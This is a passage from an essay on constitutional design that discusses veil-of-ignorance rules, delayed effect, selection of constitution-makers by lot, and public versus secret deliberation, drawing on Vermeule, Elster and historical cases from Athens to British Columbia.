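| Anyone with one particular surname who steals from now on | Yes | No |

Legislators who pass the second statute may not know exactly whom it will condemn, but if they know that they and their allies have never stolen, they know it can punish only outsiders. The third statute applies only to people with Vermeule's own surname, and he supposes that only one person has it and that no other law against theft exists. That person can avoid punishment by not stealing, but the legislators can make the penalty as harsh as they like because it will never apply to them.

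Even the first statute may not restrain legislators much. A rich legislator who never expects to steal has little to fear from it and may readily choose a cruel penalty for the poor. A general law makes him cautious only if he could plausibly break it himself, and Vermeule accepts that this risk may be very small in practice.

Drafters can also single out a small group without naming anyone, so courts need a test for when a law is too specific. One proposed test is whether the law defines a closed group that nobody can enter or leave. But courts applying this test might strike down a harmless safety rule, such as one requiring people with epilepsy to hold a licence before operating dangerous machinery. Another test is whether the legislature meant to punish the group. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for current or former Communist Party members to serve as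 union officers. The second test is more sensible, but it requires judges to assess legislators' motives, which a veil rule should make unnecessary.

Both bans cover only burdens, so they do not stop a legislature from rewarding its friends by name. Many state constitutions do restrict such favours, and federal courts can strike down some of them as unequal treatment.

### Why durability is a weak restraint

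Brennan and Buchanan argued that founders become less partisan when they choose rules that will last. Other scholars have applied this idea to decisions made under a constitution. Judges who follow precedent know that if they protect a left-wing speaker today, they may have to protect a right-wing one later. When Republicans in Congress impeached a Democratic president in 1998, they could expect Democrats to one day apply the same standard to a Republican. Difficult amendment procedures should have a similar effect, since the people who pass an amendment will have to live with it in circumstances they cannot foresee.

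Vermeule doubts that durability restrains anyone much. One reason is discounting, giving less weight to gains and losses the further away they are. Suppose a party will govern for four years and expects to be in opposition permanently after that. It can adopt a permanent rule that gives the governing party 10 a year and takes 10 a year from the opposition. The table shows what the rule is worth to the party at different discount rates. The last column assumes that the rule takes effect only after four years.

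| Weight of each year compared with the year before | Gain in office | Loss in opposition | Total | Total with a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.4 | 65.6 | −31.2 | −65.6 |
| 80% | 29.5 | 20.5 | +9.0 | −20.5 |
| 70% | 25.3 | 8.0 | +17.3 | −8.0 |

If the rule takes effect at once, a party that gives each year 90 percent of the weight it gives the year before will reject it. A party that gives each year less than about 84 percent of the weight of the year before will adopt the rule, even though it expects to be the victim from the fifth year onwards.

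Even a party that does not discount future gains may ignore the distant future, because it knows much more about the next few years. Suppose the same party has an even chance of governing in each year after the fourth. Its expected gain in each of those years is zero, so the rule is worth 40 whether it lasts five years or five hundred. Making the rule more durable adds uncertainty but does not reduce its expected value, so only a party that dislikes risk has a reason to hesitate to adopt it.

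Vermeule's remaining objection is that people can evade decisions that are supposed to last. They can make a decision too narrow to govern any other case. In *Bush v. Gore*, for example, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court said its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances". Later decision-makers can also overturn an inconvenient precedent or find a way around it. People who expect this gain nothing by restraining themselves. Republicans in 1998 could assume that Democrats would interpret the precedent to suit themselves anyway, in which case moderation would have been "unilateral disarmament".

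Posner and Sunstein (2016), in *Institutional Flip-Flops*, provide evidence that such expectations are realistic. They describe officials who passionately defend an institutional principle and abandon it when it no longer helps their side. For example, the filibuster lets a Senate minority block a vote by prolonging debate, and some Democrats have defended it under a Republican president and rejected it under a Democratic one. Posner and Sunstein attribute such reversals to "merits bias", a form of motivated reasoning in which people's immediate political goals make a difficult institutional question seem to have an obvious answer. They support this explanation with survey evidence, but add that some reversals may come from compromises within a group or from learning. People who have lived under a powerful president, for instance, may have good reason to want more limits on the office.

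Merits bias makes precedent an even weaker restraint, because an official can sincerely believe that an earlier decision does not apply. This bias also strengthens the case for settling questions about institutions before anyone knows which party will benefit.

### Postponing the effect

Delaying when a rule takes effect partly fixes the weakness of durability, because it removes the period that decision-makers can predict. With a four-year delay, the party in the example loses from the partisan rule at every discount rate, because it will be out of office when the rule begins. However, the loss is small for a party that discounts heavily, so another party could win its vote with a minor favour. The delay must also last longer than the party's hold on power. A party certain to govern for ten years could wait four years and still benefit for the next six.

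Vermeule interprets two provisions of the United States Constitution as delay rules. One is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, under which a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election. Madison proposed it in 1789 because he thought it improper to let any group take public money "to put in their pockets". The states did not finish ratifying it until 1992. Legislators who expect to lose their seats have the most reason to vote for an immediate pay rise, but the least reason to vote for one that takes effect after the election.

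The amendment has less effect on members with safe seats, who can be almost certain of receiving the pay rise. It has even less effect on most senators, because only about a third of them face re-election at any House election. Vermeule treats this as a compromise, since waiting until every senator had faced the voters would take three elections.

The Emoluments Clause bars members of Congress, until their current term ends, from any federal civil office that Congress created or made better paid during that term. Without this rule, a legislator could vote for a new office in return for the president's promise to appoint him. The delay makes the promise less reliable because the president may have left office by then, or the legislator may have lost his seat and with it his power to punish a president who breaks the promise. An early proposal at Philadelphia would have barred members from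 every federal office for up to a year after their term. Madison offered the narrower rule as a "middle ground" because some delegates feared that a broad ban would keep ambitious people out of Congress. Congress has since avoided the rule by cutting an office's pay back to the old level before the president appoints a legislator.

A delay rule has to measure the delay from each new decision, because a fixed date does not keep decision-makers unsure who will benefit. The Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. By the time Congress passed its ban in 1807, its members knew exactly who would gain and lose.

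Elster applies the same tactic to founders by proposing to delay when a constitution takes effect, so that they would have to "put themselves in the place of all". He calls the proposal "admittedly unrealistic" and, in an earlier passage that Vermeule quotes, "utopian and probably undesirable", since waiting is "an unaffordable luxury" in a crisis. Waiting is also politically dangerous because, as the starting date approaches, groups that discover they will lose have a growing reason to stop the constitution from taking effect.

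Delay is more practical for amending a constitution that works tolerably well. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested that constitutional reforms take effect long after they are adopted, so that those who adopt them are less able to favour their own descendants. Ned Foley develops the idea in an essay whose abstract appears on Election Law Blog. He proposes a nonpartisan "Posterity College", to which each state would send as many members as it has votes in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president.

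### Lost information and lost energy

Uncertainty about who will benefit often comes with ignorance about other things. A regulator from outside an industry is less biased than one who has worked in it and may have friends there, but also understands it less well. If every law took effect ten years after its adoption, legislators would find it hard to favour themselves, but the country would always live under laws written for the conditions of a decade earlier.

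This loss of information helps to explain why veil rules are rare, but not why the United States Constitution applies them mainly to Congress. A president can pardon a friend for past crimes, and prosecutors can choose which past offenders to charge. The Constitution could have required both to follow general rules announced in advance. Judges may not need veil rules because they have life tenure and strict procedures to keep them impartial, but presidents have neither. Vermeule thinks the loss of information is too flexible an explanation, since one can account for any arrangement by assuming that information matters more wherever veil rules are absent.

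His own explanation is that veil rules also reduce "energy", the framers' word for an institution's readiness to act. If self-interest is the strongest motive for action, people who cannot tell how a decision will benefit them will make fewer decisions. The framers thought legislatures did too much, and Madison complained that each legislative interference with private rights was "but the first link of a long chain of repetitions". But Alexander Hamilton wanted an active president and hoped that personal attachment to the office would help make him one. The framers therefore had reason to accept some self-interested decisions from the president to keep him active.

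Vermeule offers this as an interpretation of the Constitution, not as a history of what the framers intended or as advice for new constitutions. The interpretation fits the framers' writings better than the alternatives do, though it depends on how much energy one thinks each branch needs. He adds that the pattern may now be backwards, because Congress has delegated broad lawmaking powers to the executive. The Administrative Procedure Act partly compensates by limiting arbitrary and retroactive agency decisions.

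Elster warns that constitution-makers with no stake in the outcome may also lose interest in the work. From 1789 onwards, French assemblies published the names of members who missed roll calls, hoping to shame them into attending.

### Who will impose the veil?

Most veil rules bind officials who did not write them. But a constituent assembly has no constitution above it, and those who convene assemblies rarely manage to control them, so its members would usually have to impose a veil rule on themselves. A majority that supports a partisan electoral law because it expects to gain from it will also vote against a ten-year delay, which would deprive it of ten years of that gain. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others.

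Decision-makers do sometimes impose such rules on themselves. The French deputies of 1791 did, though by Elster's account many of them acted because they cared how they looked to others, a separate pressure that existed before the rule. Madison's pay amendment also began in Congress, but members gave up only the chance of an immediate pay rise.

Sherman's remark in 1886 suggests another way self-interested people might come to accept such a rule. Senators could agree on how to count disputed votes because none of them knew which party the next dispute would favour. A veil rule can therefore settle a question while people are still unsure who will gain from the answer. Leaders of a party that already expects to win every future dispute would need some other reason to accept the rule.

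## Choosing constitution-makers by lot

A party that expects to gain from an electoral law is unlikely to vote for a delay, but the country could let other people write the law. Selection by lot, or sortition, means choosing people at random for a public task, as courts do with jurors. If a lottery filled a constituent assembly, nobody could campaign for a seat, buy one or rig the contest.

Chance can also determine what happens to the drafters afterwards. Vermeule imagines assigning legislators to districts at random, so that they gain little by pandering to the voters of any one district. He also cites John McGinnis's proposal to staff the US Supreme Court with randomly picked panels of lower-court judges. Judges voting on which cases the Court should hear would not know who would decide them.

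A lottery creates a veil of ignorance only if it decides the drafters' own future positions. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's people live in the north and 40 percent in the south. An assembly of 100 has to choose between a tax law that leaves each northerner with 7 and each southerner with 1, and a law that leaves everyone with 5. If a lottery picks the members and they vote selfishly, northerners will have a majority about 97 percent of the time and will adopt the law that favours the north. Now suppose that a lottery after the vote decides where each member will live, with a 60 percent chance of the north. Each member can then expect 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6 under the law that favours the north, and so has a selfish reason to prefer the law that leaves everyone with 5.

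Offices, districts and starting dates are easier to randomize than religion or place of residence. A lottery cannot change anyone's religion, and no country is likely to make its citizens move to a randomly chosen region. A lottery could therefore keep drafters from knowing whether they will hold power, but not whether they belong to a minority.

### Stone's sanitizing effect

The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lotteries make sense when it is important to keep reasons out of a decision. In a fair draw, nothing about the candidates affects who wins. This prevents bribes and party loyalty from influencing the choice, which Stone calls the sanitizing effect, but it also means that honesty and skill don't count. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's rule is that a lottery is the proper method when the bad reasons it keeps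 out outweigh the good ones.

A draw may not keep reasons out of the selection, since someone has to decide whose names go into it. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) describes a court case about juries in Atlantic City. The list of potential jurors had about 180,000 names, although only 130,000 people were of the right age, so many people had two chances of selection. Officials also sorted surnames by their fifth letter, which put large numbers of Jewish names on some panels and Italian names on others. These effects seem to have been accidental, but a dishonest official could produce them deliberately.

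Whether the bad reasons outweigh the good ones depends on the task. Elster thinks few if any objective characteristics reliably indicate public spirit, so a designer who wants impartial delegates loses little by drawing them at random. The loss of competence is more serious, but he suggests a cross-section of the population might still outperform a group of abler individuals because its members know more about where the problems are. In his 2012 review of Stone's book, Vermeule accepts the trade-off but says nobody can settle it in advance for every case. He adds a justification he thinks Stone neglects, which is that people who disagree about what counts as a good reason, such as need or merit, may all accept a lottery as their second choice.

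Even where a lottery excludes more bad reasons than good ones, Stone's argument covers only how people get their seats. In the tax law example, an honest draw still produces a northern majority that votes for the north. The lottery removes the interests of people who seek office, but leaves the interests that members share with other citizens. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone conclude in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that random selection contributes most when it picks citizens as impartial guardians of a democratic system. Writing electoral law suits this role well, because politicians have the most to gain from distorting it. A lottery would have done less for Bulgaria's Turkish-speaking minority in 1990, because a randomly chosen assembly would also have had a large ethnic Bulgarian majority.

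### Athens, Florence and Venice

Athens filled its council and nearly all its offices by lot, but elected its generals and a few magistrates whose work required special qualifications. In the fourth century BC, panels of citizens called nomothetai, or lawgivers, decided on changes to the city's permanent laws. Like a jury, they heard arguments for and against a proposal and then voted. According to Elster, Athens chose them by lot from the citizens who presented themselves on the day, although historians disagree about how the selection worked. Choosing them this way would have left little time to identify and bribe them, but it may have made them less representative. Women, slaves and resident foreigners, who together made up most of the adult population, could not take part.

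Florence and Venice chose office-holders by lot, not lawmakers. In fourteenth-century Florence, local bodies nominated several thousand candidates every three years, and a committee of 144 voted on each one in secret. The names of those who won two-thirds of the votes went into bags, from which officials drew a new government every two months. Nobody announced who had passed, and Elster thinks the belief that "my turn may come" probably kept many citizens loyal, even some whom the committee had rejected. Factions could not bribe future office-holders because they did not know who would be chosen.

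This comes closer to a veil than the Athenian system does, since a Florentine considering how much power the government should have did not know whether he would ever serve in it. But the historian Leonardo Bruni complained in the early fifteenth century that chance put unworthy people into office, and that men who never had to compete for votes had less reason to behave prudently. The city later drew nearly half of the government from separate bags, filled with names that the oligarchy had carefully selected from its own ranks.

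Venice tried to keep some of the good reasons by alternating lotteries with elections. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, it chose its doge, the head of state, in the following way.

| Who named the group | Size of the group | Left after a draw |
|---|---|---|
| The lot, from the Great Council | 30 | 9 |
| Those 9, by election | 40 | 12 |
| Those 12, by election | 25 | 9 |
| Those 9, by election | 45 | 11 |
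| Those 11, by election | 41 | No draw: the 41 elected the doge |

Voters could consider a candidate's ability at each election. The draws made it hard for a faction to plan ahead, because it could not tell which of its supporters would remain in the next round. But membership of the Great Council became largely hereditary after 1297, so the procedure protected noble families from one another without protecting other Venetians from the nobility.

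### British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia let randomly selected citizens decide whether to propose a new electoral system. Under the existing rules, the governing Liberals had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001, and the opposition, with 42 percent of the vote, had won the other two, according to the final report of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004).

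Elections BC, British Columbia's electoral office, drew names from the voters' list to reflect the age and sex makeup of each district's population. The assembly's technical report gives the number of people at each stage.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received a letter | 23,034 |
| Replied that they were interested | 1,715 |
| Attended a selection meeting | 964 |
| Became members in the final draw | 158 |

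At the meetings, staff explained the work, 50 people withdrew, and a draw from the remaining names picked one man and one woman for each district. A later check found almost no members with Aboriginal ties, so the chair got the government's permission to add two Aboriginal members, also by lot. The Notre Dame review argues that Stone treats two separate requirements, equal chances and the absence of favouritism, as one. British Columbia's quotas meant that voters did not all have the same chance of selection, but nobody could use the quotas to give a friend a seat.

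The members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems. They then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In October they compared two proportional systems in detail and chose the single transferable vote (STV) by 123 votes to 31. Under STV, voters rank the candidates in districts with several seats. If a voter's favourite has no chance of winning, or has more votes than needed, the vote moves to the next choice. The members rejected the existing plurality system by 142 votes to 11 and recommended STV by 146 to 7.

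A governing party with 77 seats would hardly have written this proposal for its own benefit. The assembly members expected STV to abolish safe seats, loosen party discipline and make single-party majorities rare. Their regional interests may still have influenced the details. They proposed districts of two or three seats in the north and south-east, and of four to seven seats in the more populous south. Districts with fewer seats keep rural representatives closer to their voters but give less proportional results. The smaller number of seats in these districts could be a concession to rural members or simply a sensible response to long distances.

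The proposal needed 60 percent of the valid votes in a referendum on 17 May 2005, and a majority in at least 48 districts, to bind the government. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports 57.69 percent in favour, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The same proposal won 39.1 percent in a second referendum in 2009, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

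Others soon copied the method. Warren and Pearse's *Designing Deliberative Democracy* mentions similar assemblies elsewhere in Canada and in the Netherlands. *What's next for deliberative democracy?*, by the campaign group Mehr Demokratie, traces Ireland's citizens' assemblies to the Irish academic David Farrell, who had briefed the members in British Columbia. Irish voters later approved constitutional amendments on same-sex marriage and abortion that such bodies had recommended. Unlike electoral law, those questions did not directly affect politicians' own seats.

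### Volunteers, staff and the agenda

Only about 7 percent of the people who received a letter in British Columbia replied that they were interested. People who disliked the existing electoral system had more reason to volunteer, which may partly explain why 95 percent of the members who voted supported STV, compared with 58 percent of voters in the referendum. But the members had also studied the subject for months, and it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each factor mattered. The assembly was also older than the province. People aged 56 to 70 made up 28 percent of the members but 17 percent of adults, although those over 70 were underrepresented.

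Self-selection does not bring back the abuses that the lottery is meant to prevent. A party could not just send its activists, because each would have to receive a letter and then be chosen in the final draw. Compulsory service would make an assembly more representative, but unwilling drafters might neglect the work. In British Columbia, only one member withdrew in eleven months, and attendance was nearly perfect.

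Inexperienced members also depend heavily on staff. In British Columbia, the chief research officer planned the teaching, led the members through their detailed discussions and took the lead in drafting the reports. Elster expects a similar problem with lottery voting, in which a ballot drawn at random decides who wins each seat. Representatives would come and go, and permanent officials would gain power over them. British Columbia's assembly had some safeguards. The legislature unanimously approved the government's nominee for chair, and a legislative committee confirmed the senior staff. The assembly published its teaching materials online, and members helped to choose which advocates would address them. These measures made open manipulation difficult but could not remove subtler influence, such as the order in which lecturers presented the systems or the examples they used.

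Whoever convenes an assembly chosen by lot can also protect his own interests by limiting what it discusses. British Columbia's government told its assembly to consider only how ballots are "translated into elected members", and required any new system to be compatible with Canada's constitution and parliamentary government. Many people at the hearings wanted to talk about how parties choose their candidates, but the members made no recommendations on this. The assembly thought the narrow mandate had helped it finish on time, and a group of beginners could hardly have redesigned the whole political system in a year. Still, a ruler who wanted to keep his powers could let a fair lottery choose the drafters and then forbid them to discuss those powers. British Columbia's politicians also set the 60 percent threshold that kept the proposal from passing.

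### Why lotteries are rare

Elster argues that people resist lotteries because they want to base their choices on reasons, and will look for reasons even when none exist. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people could take one of two apartments or keep looking and risk losing both. More people kept looking when both apartments were good, each better in some way, than when both were poor but one was clearly better. They apparently cared more about an easy decision than about a good apartment. People also find it hard to accept a lottery once they have lost it. A commander who chose his plan of attack by coin toss, even for sound strategic reasons, could expect harsh criticism if the attack failed.

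Elster repeats this explanation in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), where he writes that we prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting reason's limits. Vermeule applies it to American law, where courts select jury pools and judicial panels at random and agencies have awarded radio frequencies by lottery, but neither the text of the Constitution nor constitutional doctrine openly uses chance. Some of the framers must have known about the ancient precedents. Vermeule suggests that they avoided lotteries because they thought reason should guide constitutional design, though he does not investigate the history.

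Elster's explanation works best for decisions that have no right answer, such as which of two equally fit parents should have custody of a child. But there are good reasons to prefer some constitution-makers to others, and the case for a lottery is that the people choosing them may act on bad reasons. Self-interest probably explains more of the resistance to a lottery here, since established politicians would have to give up seats they expect to win. British Columbia's Liberals promised a citizens' assembly while in opposition, after losing the 1996 election despite winning the most votes.

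## Public and secret debate among constitution-makers

Debating in public may change what politicians dare to ask for when they write a constitution, without replacing them as a lottery would. In a private meeting, a party can admit that it wants an electoral law because the law would win it more seats, but in front of voters it has to explain why the law would be good for the country.

### Arguing and bargaining

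In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, a French translation of a 1995 essay, Elster (2005) distinguishes two ways of reaching agreement. People argue when they try to persuade one another with reasons, and bargain when they exchange threats and promises. An argument succeeds if listeners think it valid, while a threat succeeds if they believe the speaker would carry it out. A small state argues when it says that equal votes in the Senate are fair, and bargains when it threatens to walk out without them.

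Most negotiations involve both threats and arguments. A union and an employer can threaten each other with strikes and lockouts, but they can only argue about next year's inflation, because no threat will change it. Speakers also disguise threats as warnings about events they claim not to control. For example, a union leader may say that he could not stop his members from striking, when in fact he could.

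Delegates at Philadelphia also recast threats as predictions. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that the small states would find a foreign ally. Five days later he explained that he had only meant that foreign powers might see an advantage in helping them. Hugh Williamson defended Gouverneur Morris's remark about the sword as a prediction of what anarchy would bring. The convention met in secret, so neither man was trying to impress voters. Apparently the delegates disliked open threats even among themselves.

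### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Elster gives several reasons why a selfish speaker might appeal to principle. Delegates with no stake may find the principle persuasive. Opponents may give way to someone who seems too principled to compromise, and losers can accept defeat more easily if the winner offers a general reason. A social norm also discourages openly pleading one's own interest, and Elster expects this norm to be stronger in public and in constituent assemblies.

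Jon Elster uses the phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" for the pressure on self-interested speakers in public to argue, and partly to act, as if they were impartial. A speaker needs a principle that supports his proposal, but if the principle fits his interest too perfectly, nobody will believe him, so he may have to propose something that benefits him less. Once he has announced the principle, he also has to keep to it when it works against him, or people will conclude that he never meant it.

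In one of Elster's examples, rich people want a tax cut. They could claim that cutting taxes only for the rich would eventually help everyone, but listeners would be suspicious. The hypothetical figures below show how an audience could change what the rich propose. A proposal's expected value is its worth to the rich multiplied by its chance of adoption.

| Who gets the tax cut | Value to the rich | Chance in secret | Chance in public | Expected value in secret | Expected value in public |
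|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rich | 100 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 10 |
| Some of the rich and some of the poor | 60 | 60% | 60% | 36 | 36 |
| Only the poor | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The rich are equally selfish in secret and in public debate. In secret they do best by demanding a cut for themselves alone, but in public they do best by demanding one that includes some of the poor.

Oliver Ellsworth, a delegate at Philadelphia, owned federal but not state debt certificates, and he argued that the new government should take over only the federal debts. Elster suggests that an audience might have induced him to include the state debts. However, Roger Sherman and Rufus King, who held only state debts, also spoke without an audience and argued for taking over all debts.

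The pressure to be consistent depends on how people judge hypocrites. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, point out that people do not let good words offset bad actions, and that they condemn a mismatch between words and actions even if they would accept either alone. A small party that has called proportional representation the only democratic system therefore risks condemnation if it changes its mind after growing large. Many parties take that risk, as Britain's Labour Party did in the early 1920s. Elster thinks consistency matters only to speakers who want others to believe they are sincere. A good argument can persuade neutral listeners who know why the speaker is making it.

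Hypocrisy may also do little to make a proposal fairer. In the 1920s Yale University wanted fewer Jewish students but avoided an open quota after a scandal at Harvard. Instead it adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy was less discriminatory than a quota, because it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a non-Jewish New Yorker, but it was also harder to recognize as discrimination.

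Listeners who distrust arguments that serve the speaker's interests may reject sound ones too. In August 1789 Sieyès, a clergyman, opposed abolishing the tithe (the church's levy on harvests) without compensation. Elster considers his arguments perfectly valid, but Sieyès lost much of his prestige by making them.

### Closed doors in Philadelphia, open galleries in Paris

The 55 delegates at Philadelphia admitted no spectators and agreed to keep their debates secret. Madison later explained that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to defend it for the sake of consistency. In secret, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. The delegates sometimes met as a "committee of the whole", where the entire Convention could take nonbinding preliminary votes. Elster finds that some delegates changed their minds during the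 debates. The pressure to be consistent in public can therefore keep honest speakers from admitting they were wrong, even though it can also restrain selfish ones.

Secrecy also made hard bargaining easier. Southern delegates made little effort to defend slavery as morally right and relied on their threat to leave. Elster thinks public debate could have forced them to be more guarded. But an audience of southern slaveowners might have encouraged them to demand more.

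The French assembly's hall at Versailles had room for between 1,000 and 2,000 spectators, who applauded and sometimes hissed. Deputies usually read out speeches they had already written, addressing the galleries and the newspapers more than one another. Elster has not come across any publicly expressed change of opinion in the assembly's records, though he may have missed some in the more than 20,000 pages.

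When deputies changed their votes, it was often out of fear. They normally voted by standing up or staying seated, which made it hard for spectators to record individual votes. A roll call made this easy. *The night of August 4, 1789* (Elster, 2007) reports that a first vote by standing and sitting produced a majority for an absolute royal veto, and that a roll call then reversed it. One moderate deputy reported that colleagues had told him they did not want their wives and children to have their throats cut. Moderates did much better in the secret elections for the assembly's president than in open votes on policy. This suggests that the open votes understated their support, although deputies might also have voted for a moderate president out of personal respect.

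The assembly originally planned to meet in full only two days a week and to work in committees the rest of the time. Jean-Joseph Mounier, the leader of the moderates, valued committees because they encouraged cool reasoning and protected members from vanity and fear of disapproval. The radical deputy Bouche objected that they weakened revolutionary fervour. The assembly switched to full sessions every morning and committees in the afternoon, and soon held only full sessions.

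In the 1995 essay, Elster tentatively ranks arguing in secret as the best combination. He prefers arguing to bargaining in either setting because it tends to produce fairer results. He prefers secrecy to publicity for either kind of discussion because speakers are then less likely to lock themselves into positions or try to outdo one another. But secrecy encourages bargaining and publicity encourages arguing, so in practice the choice is often between secret bargaining and public argument. He does not say which of these is better in general.

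Elster advises assemblies to hold committee discussions in secret and plenary debates in public. He thinks Philadelphia had too little publicity and the French assembly too much, and that Spain may have come closer to the right balance in 1978. Spain's drafters kept their committee proceedings secret and let parties submit drafts of individual provisions but not of whole constitutions. The advice is sensible, but the contrast between Philadelphia and Paris is weak evidence for it. The French assembly was about twenty times larger and met close to an angry capital, so it might have produced more speechmaking and fear even with its galleries empty.

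### The night of 4 August 1789

The French deputies voted unanimously to abolish feudalism, and nobles, towns and provinces all gave up privileges. Elster finds that self-interest played a part, along with fear, enthusiasm and spite, although the vote looks like an extreme case of the civilizing force of hypocrisy, with privileged people competing in public to seem generous.

In July, peasants had attacked castles and burned property records. According to the historian John Markoff, 53 percent of the actions against lords involved damage to property and 3 percent involved violence against the lords themselves. Bad news from the provinces reached the assembly around 28 July and again around 2 August. The news explains why the deputies felt they had to act, but not why they chose concessions. They first proposed repression, on 3 August. A committee was still recommending it on the evening of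 4 August when a nobleman, the vicomte de Noailles, argued for concessions instead.

Many deputies proposed sacrifices that would fall on others. Noailles called for an end to feudal rights, from which he had no income, but not to the royal pensions on which he depended. The marquis de Foucauld, who had no pension, proposed abolishing those. Other sacrifices were real, though not always voluntary. One deputy wrote to his constituents that their city was going to lose its privileges anyway and would benefit from a reputation for having given them up freely.

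The audience may have been smaller that night than at earlier sessions, and few writers think the galleries had much direct influence on the decrees. But journalists were present, and the deputies were watching one another. Mirabeau, one of the assembly's outstanding members, stayed away because he did not want to lose popularity by resisting in vain. Several others who disapproved kept quiet, so the unanimous vote overstated the support for the decrees. The deputies also ignored a week-old rule requiring them to discuss constitutional and legislative proposals on three different days, and one of them said that an impulse of patriotism did not need three days.

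Outside pressure is easier to see in the abolition of the tithe. On 4 August the assembly proposed to let peasants buy their way out of it, which would have compensated the church. A week later it abolished the tithe without compensation. The clergy resisted throughout 10 August and gave way the next day, again unanimously. The deputy Adrien Duquesnoy saw no reason for the change except fear of violence from Paris. Another deputy reported overhearing a colleague suggest a roll call, so that people in the room could take down opponents' names and denounce them. Duquesnoy's account is a guess and the other is hearsay, but together they plausibly explain why the clergy gave way overnight.

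Self-interest still influenced the decision despite the pressure. Sieyès hinted that landowning deputies wanted to abolish the tithe because their land would then rise in value. Nobles kept silent while the clergy lost its income, apparently hoping that peasants would then push less hard to end feudal dues.

Elster concludes that these mixed and often petty motives served the general interest. He later added that the deputies might not have broken so cleanly with the past if they had met behind closed doors. They quickly told their constituents about the decrees, which made it hard to retreat openly. In 1790 the assembly nevertheless passed laws that undermined the decrees, and France did not abolish all feudal rights without compensation until July 1793.

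### Lobbyists and central bankers

The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied whether publicity affects the behaviour of business lobbyists, who have an obvious stake in the decisions they try to influence. *Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin 2007) sets out two rival predictions. Theorists of deliberation expect publicity to make people argue in terms of the public interest instead of bargaining for themselves, while negotiation theorists warn that it can sharpen divisions and make problems harder to solve.

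For *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in various scenarios, and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters. He concluded that the positive force of publicity seems overrated, because business lobbyists have to adapt to the norms of the forum even behind closed doors. This fits Bedford's retreat from his threat in the closed Convention. But lobbyists cannot vote on laws themselves, so they depend more on persuasion than a party with a majority in a constituent assembly does.

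Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, did not know until 1993 that its staff had kept transcripts of its meetings for years. That year, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after this change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

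In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse what members talked about at 149 meetings. They compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers had more cause to worry about their reputations. After 1993 the newcomers brought more data to the discussion of the economy but conformed more when the committee discussed policy. Hansen and his colleagues judged that the gain from better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

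These findings support Madison's view that people speak less freely when they expect others to read their words. But the findings reveal little about whether publicity restrains self-interest, because committee members usually have no large personal stake in the interest rate.

### An audience able to punish

People may not follow a debate even when it is open to them. Naurin (2017), in *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU*, distinguishes transparency, which makes information available, from publicity, which requires the information to reach people. He also distinguishes plenary sessions from committees. An open plenary has little effect if the decisions are made elsewhere. In Nepal, for example, informal bargaining largely bypassed the assembly before the country adopted its 2015 constitution, according to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*.

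An informed audience must also be able to punish delegates, for example by voting them out, refusing to ratify the text or damaging their reputations. Elster adds that the people who punish openly selfish speakers must ultimately do so for disinterested reasons. He speculates that a few sincerely impartial people may be enough to make many others imitate them. If the audience has interests of its own, speakers will try to satisfy those instead. Radicals in Paris punished moderate deputies for how they voted, whether or not those votes were selfish.

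The Philadelphia delegates debated in secret but still had to publish the constitution and persuade nine states to ratify it, so they had to defend it with arguments that others could accept. A ruler who needs nobody's approval and cannot be removed could publish all his deliberations and still have no selfish reason to change the rules he chose.

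## Contract, coordination and conflict as explanations of constitutions

Courts, veil rules and open debates restrain the powerful only if the powerful obey the constitution that provides for them. In *Parchment and Politics*, Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why a popular president would respect a legal limit that blocked a war he thought vital. Lawyers usually answer that the courts would stop him. Levinson, quoting Matthew Stephenson, replies that this does not explain why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

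Madison also worried that written limits on government would not hold, and called them "parchment barriers". In 1788 he wrote to Thomas Jefferson that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written ban would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. He hoped instead to give power to officials whose own interests would lead them to defend the constitution. Levinson points out that this works only if the institutions that give those officials their power are hard to abolish, and Madison never explained why they would be. A majority strong enough to ignore a bill of rights might also ignore the rules for electing the Senate.

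Theorists have explained constitutions as contracts for mutual gain, as ways of coordinating behaviour, and as results of conflict between unequal sides. All three can apply to founders who know exactly who they are and what they want.

### Exchanging restraints

In earlier work with Tullock, Buchanan assumed that founders were uncertain about their future interests. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he tried to do without that assumption, and without assuming that people start as equals. He imagines two people on an island with no law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing his own behaviour. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution.

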